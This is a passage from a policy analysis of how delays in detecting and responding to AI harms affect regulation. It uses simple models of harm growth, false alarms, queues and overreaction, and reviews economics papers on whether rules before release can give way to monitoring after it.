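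The difference between six years for drugs and a few months for the AI incidents of 2026 does not show that AI oversight is faster, because the drug figure runs until a drug is withdrawn and most of the AI cases have not yet led to a comparable measure. The causes of the AI incidents were also easier to establish because the companies had logs of what the models did.

### Which step was slow

The five cases with enough dates to compare divide into two groups.

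| Case | Until someone able to act noticed | Until the government knew | From then to a lasting measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 more days | |
| First visa application | At least three and a half months | Probably one to two more weeks | |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 more days | Unfinished |
| Grok images | Days | None | About six months to the EU ban |
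| Robodebt | None, given the early warning | None | Almost five years |

In the three incidents from developers' own tests, detection took longer than notification. In the two public harms, nearly all the time went into deciding what to do. Notification was never the longest step, but it accounted for about a third of the time before Australia knew. It is the easiest delay to remove, since the company already has the information and only needs to send it.

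Which step took longest in the developers' incidents could still change. If Australia's law took effect on 1 July 2027, that would be 294 days after OpenAI's email, more than three times as long as detection and notification together. Whether detection or decision was the slow step in the Medicare case depends on whether the response means the work to secure the portal, which began within days, or rules for the next incident, which will take at least several months.

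In the faster cases, someone was able to act at once. Hugging Face was monitoring its own servers and stopped an intrusion that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as lasting five days. Because California controlled Waymo's permits, it could bar the company from the state's freeways six days after Waymo cars entered a closure.

### The incidents missing from the record

The table can include only incidents that someone has detected, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose 100 incidents begin in June, and companies find 50 of them after two months and the other 50 after a year. Someone who counts in December sees only the first 50 and calculates an average delay of two months, although the true average is seven.

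Luck also played a large part in which cases became known. OpenAI found the Medicare access and Anthropic found the January break-in during reviews that followed the Hugging Face breach. If that breach had not happened, or Hugging Face had not noticed it, both incidents might still be undiscovered. The detection delays in these two cases reflect when the companies decided to look as much as how good their monitoring was.

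The 2026 cases also come almost entirely from a few large developers that keep extensive logs and employ people to search them. None comes from a small company like the benefits chatbot's supplier, whose records may be gone within a month. The typical detection delay for such companies is unknown, and some of their incidents will never be detected.

Press coverage may bias the other steps in the opposite direction. If Anthropic had found the false tip the next morning and called the police, few newspapers would have written about it. Journalists are more likely to reconstruct a timeline if a company or government was embarrassingly slow, so quick notifications and unpublicized repairs are probably more common than the table suggests.

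## What faster detection changes in regulation

Faster detection reduces harm only if it makes a measure take effect sooner. Its value depends on how fast the harm grows, how long the response takes, and whether officials can handle the extra signals.

### A model of delay

Suppose a faulty product causes h new cases of harm a month at first, and this number grows at a continuous rate g as more people use the product. After L months, a measure stops the harm completely. L is the detection delay plus the response delay. The number of cases before correction is then

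(h/g) × (e^(gL) − 1)

where e is about 2.718. If the harm does not grow, the number is simply h × L.

Suppose a harm starts at 100 cases a month and doubles every six months (so g is about 0.116), and the response takes 12 months.

| | Detection takes 6 months | Detection takes 1 month | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1,800 cases | 1,300 cases | 28% |
| Doubling every six months | About 6,060 cases | About 3,020 cases | 50% |

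Early detection is more valuable when a harm is growing because it prevents the last months of harm, which are the worst. In the example, about 756 cases occur in the eighteenth month, compared with 106 in the first.

The formula depends only on the total delay, so saving a month in the response prevents as many cases as saving a month in detection. Cutting the response from 12 months to seven would also reduce the total to 3,020. Once detection takes only a month, improving it further achieves little. Even instant detection would leave about 2,600 cases, all due to the slow response, so a government in this position should spend any additional money on faster decisions.

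The model does not reflect that growth slows once most potential users have the product, that few corrections stop a harm completely, or that some harms, such as unpaid benefits, can be put right later. Earlier detection may also lengthen the response, because investigators have fewer cases from which to establish the cause: about 106 after one month, compared with about 866 after six. If the response took 17 months instead of 12 for this reason, detecting the harm five months earlier would gain nothing.

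### False alarms

*Beyond Training* (2026) recommends drug-safety surveillance as a model for monitoring AI in use, and notes that such a system has to find rare, severe signals in a long tail of others. This is expensive because real cases are rare.

Suppose a unit receives 10,000 signals a year, including complaints, online posts and alerts from logs, and 1% of them concern a real harm. Its screening software catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 90 real cases and 495 false ones, 585 in all. If each takes 20 hours to investigate, the unit needs 11,700 hours, or about seven staff-years, of which about six go to false alarms.

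The simplest way to detect harms sooner is to make the screen more sensitive. Suppose the unit adjusts it to catch 98% of real cases, and it now also flags 15% of false ones. The unit finds eight more real cases, but it has 1,583 signals to investigate, which takes about 19 staff-years, 12 more than before. The extra work could be worthwhile if each of the eight cases were a death, but not if most were incorrect opening hours.

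A quick second check is often a better use of resources. If a one-hour check of each flagged signal discarded four-fifths of the false alarms without losing a real case, the total work would fall from 11,700 hours to 4,365. Call handlers and sector experts can do much of this checking, leaving the scarce forensic staff to handle the remaining signals.

### Queues

Even if every report is genuine, more reports can slow the response. In the simplest queueing model, reports arrive at random at a single desk, which handles them in order and takes longer over some than others. The average time from a report's arrival to its completion, in weeks, is

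1 / (capacity per week − arrivals per week)

If nine reports arrive each week and the desk can handle 10, a report takes one week on average. If one official works slightly shorter hours and capacity falls to 9.5, the average doubles to two weeks. The desk is occupied almost all the time in both cases, so it has little spare time to catch up after a busy spell.

Better detection brings in more reports, which lengthens delays as a cut in capacity would. If a new monitoring system raises arrivals from 9 to 9.8 reports a week at a desk that can handle 10, the average time a report spends there rises from one week to five. Even if the system finds each harm three weeks earlier, the total delay is then a week longer. If more than 10 reports arrive each week, the backlog grows without limit.

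Real units can deal with urgent reports first, which protects the severe cases but makes the minor ones, which could easily include the benefits chatbot, wait even longer. A government that funds more detection therefore also has to fund some spare capacity for the response, even though the office can look overstaffed in a quiet month.

### Overreaction

A regulator can also respond too strongly to out-of-date data. Suppose a city tolerates 50 minor robotaxi blockages a month and adjusts the fleet size to reach that number. Blockages start at 100 and rise and fall with the fleet. Each month, the city sets the fleet size using its latest figures, which are from two months earlier. The table compares a city that tries to close the whole gap between reported blockages and 50 with one that tries to close half of it.

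| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockages, closing the whole gap | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Blockages, closing half the gap | 100 | 75 | 50 | 38 | 38 | 44 | 50 |

The first city reaches its target after one month, but it still has the old figure of 100, so it cuts again and takes every robotaxi off the road. It later overcorrects in the other direction and repeats the cycle indefinitely. The second city overshoots slightly and then stabilizes. With up-to-date figures, the first city could have closed the whole gap at once and stayed on target, so faster data make a strong response safer.

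*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds a similar pattern in simulations of 240 agents and an institution that responds to outdated information about them. Delay destabilised otherwise stable populations, but only when the agents adapted to the institution's behaviour. More gradual responses let the system tolerate longer delays but did not remove the problem.

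Early data also bring a risk of false alarms, because they contain few cases. If a product normally attracts two complaints a month, chance alone will produce four or more in about one month out of seven. A regulator that treated every doubling as an emergency would respond to a false alarm nearly twice a year. With 200 complaints a month, a doubling would almost never happen by chance.

*Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026) found in simulations that false alarms and delay did not make each other worse. False alarms raised a score for poor governance from about 0.043 to 0.092, and the increase was roughly the same at every length of delay. They also did not change how much delay made the system unstable. Neither faster information nor better classification therefore made up for a lack of the other. The simulations are abstract, so they show how such problems can arise but not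 how large they would be for a real regulator.

### Whether better detection justifies lighter rules before release

If a government could catch harms quickly after release, it might not need to check products so strictly beforehand. The delay model gives this idea some support. Suppose 10 out of 100 new products have a fault like the one in the first example, and a review before release would catch three of them. The review prevents about 18,200 cases when detection is slow but only about 9,100 when it is fast, while the delay it imposes on the 90 sound products stays the same.

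Economists have studied the trade-off more fully. They usually model a "social planner" who wants the best result for society as a whole, then examine how rules could make companies behave as the planner would.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch to a faster-growing technology sector by sector. If the technology turns out to be disastrous, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so a social planner adopts the technology slowly at first and speeds up later.

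Acemoglu and Lensman give a numerical example with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. By their formula, the chance that a disaster is coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. The more productive technology should spread more slowly because the damage it could do grows with its abilities. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that their conclusions depend on their assumptions.

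This model has no clear way to represent better detection. A single number determines both how soon a disaster arrives and how quickly uneventful years reassure people, so faster learning also means an earlier disaster. The model does include the ability to reverse a decision, because the planner multiplies the probability of disaster by the probability that a sector cannot switch back. Halving either probability therefore justifies the same increase in adoption at that moment. A benefits office, for example, reduces the second probability by keeping enough staff to answer the telephone without its chatbot.

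*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) assumes instead that a planner can discover harms only through use. In its two-period model, the more widely people adopt a harmful technology in the first period, the more likely the planner is to discover the harm before the second.

An invented example follows these assumptions. In each period, full adoption brings €10 million in benefits and, if the technology is harmful, €30 million in damage. There is a 35% chance that it is harmful. Without any learning, adoption would lose €0.5 million per period on average, so the planner would avoid it. With learning, the expected results over both periods, ignoring interest, are:

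| First-period decision | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| No adoption | 0 | 0 |
| Half adoption, then full if no harm appears | +€2.75 million | +€1 million |
| Full adoption | +€6 million | −€1 million |

If the planner can reverse adoption, releasing the technology everywhere is the quickest way to learn whether it is safe, and learning this quickly is worth an expected loss in the first period. If adoption is permanent, the same policy produces a net loss and a partial release is best. Gans's general results are similar. The chance to learn through use speeds up adoption when it is reversible. When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimistic planner more cautious, while a pessimistic planner may try a limited release in order to learn.

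Now suppose monitoring improves until a release to 10% of users is certain to reveal any harm. Starting at 10% is then worth €6.45 million if adoption is reversible and €5.75 million if it is not, more than any option in the table. Full release at the start gains nothing from better monitoring, since it would have revealed the harm anyway. On these assumptions, better detection favors a small first release, which could replace part of a long review but would still be a restriction.

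*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) comes closest to the question because its model allows learning at different speeds before and after release. A company pays for tests before release. After release, evidence accumulates at no direct cost, but a bad product does harm in the meantime. The planner gives up testing if the estimated probability that the product is good falls below one threshold, approves the product if the probability rises above a second, and withdraws an approved product if the probability later falls below a third.

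If the planner learned at the moment of release whether a product was bad, and could withdraw it immediately at no cost, bad products would do almost no harm and testing before release would waste money. The slower the learning or the harder the withdrawal, the more evidence the planner needs before approving a product. In the 2018 version of their paper, Henry and colleagues call regulation before release "the natural instrument" where withdrawal is very costly, as with oil drilling in sensitive areas.

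They also conclude that approval rules should be lenient, but for a different reason. Companies pay for the tests and capture only part of a good product's benefit to society. If approval is too hard to get, they may abandon products that are worth testing. Henry and colleagues recommend lower approval and withdrawal thresholds, and no liability for harm, when the benefits to others are large. When those benefits are small, approval and withdrawal should follow the planner's thresholds, and liability should discourage companies from pursuing too many risky products. "Lenient" means below the planner's ideal, so the result does not imply that a country with hardly any approval rules for AI should relax them.

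All three models assume that the authorities act as soon as they learn of a harm. The cases from 2026 and earlier show how unrealistic this can be. If a regulator needs a year to decide, however good its monitoring is, the case for light rules before release is much weaker than in the models.

Better public detection may also lead companies to look less hard for harms. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that can spend resources either on developing a product or investigating its harms, and a regulator that can investigate only after release. It finds that the rules that make the regulator behave efficiently remove the company's reason to investigate. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so discovering harm only gets the company fined. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans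 the product unless its harm is known, but then sets the fine so high that the company makes no profit even if the product is allowed.

Figueroa and colleagues mainly have in mind products that companies cannot easily modify, so their result applies less strongly to software that a developer can repair. But a company usually knows its product best, so total detection could get worse if companies monitor less as public monitoring improves. Better public monitoring is therefore one more reason to require companies to monitor too.

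A rule on how fast a product may spread can combine some checking before release with learning afterwards. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a regulator that knows less than the company and does not know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. In the model, people learn about the technology by using it and by waiting, and nobody can reverse its spread. The regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology may spread in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. This is also the only such rule that the regulator would never later have a reason to abandon.

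For the benefits chatbot, this could mean one office in the first month, five in the second and all 41 once the answers have proved correct. Faster detection would let the supplier move through these stages sooner. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, reaches a related result for risky research: a fixed tax and a strict limit on experiments. The paper compares this to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies may test a product under restrictions.

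### Where the argument fails

Faster detection does little to reduce sudden harms. If 900 of a fault's 1,000 cases occur on the first day and the rest are spread evenly over 18 months, cutting the total delay by five months prevents only about 28 cases. If an AI agent shuts down a power network, people may notice within seconds, but the damage is already done. Tests, access limits and automatic cut-offs have to be in place beforehand.

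Some harms build up slowly but are still hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to stop using chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Gans adds that markets tend to concentrate on a few technical designs, which may leave a regulator with no good alternative, and recommends public funding for other designs. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that market dominance and established routines can also lock in a harmful course. Early detection is very valuable in such cases, but only if it comes before people depend on the system, so a monitoring unit that waits for a clear pattern of injuries could act too late.

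Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, so in the delay model there may be no L at which the harm stops. Detection still helps potential victims protect themselves, for instance by fixing the software the model can attack. But detection cannot replace a decision before release, so the case for testing is strongest for these models, even if a government's monitoring is excellent.

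A regulator without legal powers can only warn the public, ask the company to act, or pass its findings to another authority. These steps often work when the company cares about its reputation. If the company refuses to act, the government learns of the harm sooner but cannot end it sooner unless a court or another regulator steps in.

### Making decisions faster

An interim measure limits a harm while the investigation continues. Suppose that in the growing-harm example a regulator can impose a restriction one month after detection, and the restriction prevents 60% of further cases. The full remedy still takes 12 months.

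| | Detection takes 6 months | Detection takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| No interim measure | About 6,060 cases | About 3,020 cases |
| Interim measure | About 3,070 cases | About 1,340 cases |

The interim measure does almost as much good as detecting the harm five months earlier, and it may need no new monitoring equipment. California's freeway ban on Waymo's cars was such a measure.

False alarms limit this approach. In the screening example, there are 5.5 false cases for every real one. Restricting every flagged product immediately would make sense only if the harm prevented in a real case were more than 5.5 times the harm caused by restricting a harmless product. A warning on a chatbot's screen easily meets that test, but shutting down a hospital's diagnostic software might not. Regulators could therefore begin with mild restrictions, such as warnings, a return to the previous version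 or a halt to new customers, and go further as the evidence improves. An automatic expiry date would keep a temporary restriction from becoming permanent through lack of review.

Officials can save more time by agreeing in advance what will happen if a measurement crosses a threshold. For example, if the benefits chatbot is tested on 200 questions every night, its supplier could promise to restore the previous version when there are too many errors. If the chatbot normally gets 1% of questions wrong, it would reach a limit of five errors by chance on about 19 nights a year, but a limit of 10 less than once in 50 years. If 20 of the questions were about carers with part-time jobs and an update made all those answers wrong, the errors would still exceed the higher limit, and the supplier would restore the old version the next morning.

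US medical device regulation already uses advance agreement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the FDA's "predetermined change control plan", in which a manufacturer sets out how an AI device may change after approval and what would trigger a new review. The manufacturer can then make the agreed changes without a fresh authorisation each time. According to the same paper, the FDA's monitoring after approval is weaker than its review beforehand. This matters because a trigger works only if someone is checking whether it has been met.

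Plans of this kind also help with frequent updates. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "control lag" for when important changes to a system come faster than anyone can assess them and respond. If a supplier updates its product every week and an assessment takes six weeks, officials will be judging a version six updates old. The paper adds that this need not be dangerous, because existing restrictions may already cover the change or the company may postpone it. An agreed list of permitted changes makes it easier to tell which updates can go ahead and which should wait.

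Regulators will need to revise the risk thresholds at which they intervene. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI that controls robots and other machines, proposes testing revisable triggers in pilots for particular sectors. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, propose principles for setting such thresholds. Companies will learn to stay just below any fixed number, and *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* warns that they can satisfy formal requirements while the underlying harm continues. Changing some of the test questions without notice would make this harder.

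A legislature cannot revise technical thresholds every few months, but it can delegate the task. It could define the harm to prevent and the maximum penalty, and let a regulator set the measurements and deadlines within those limits. The regulator could then issue urgent rules that lapse after, say, six months unless it consults the public and confirms them. This saves time only if the regulator has the technical staff to write good rules. Companies can still challenge the rules in court.

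Gans discusses a more radical proposal by Hadfield and Clark, in which the government sets the required outcomes and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find effective methods. They could probably recruit engineers and change their rules faster than a ministry. But Gans acknowledges that the companies could gain too much influence over their regulators, and the regulators would have the same conflict of interest as testing firms that developers pay.

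Such delegation has gone far in aviation, where the US regulator has long let manufacturers certify parts of their own aircraft. Henry and colleagues cite a 2015 audit report in which one manufacturer had approved 90% of the design decisions for its aircraft. They also note that the Boeing 737 MAX took only 394 days from its first flight to certification, and that the government grounded it after two fatal crashes. An AI regulator could safely delegate routine tests, but it should keep the power to order interim measures, because a company's own certifier would have to admit a mistake before it could act.
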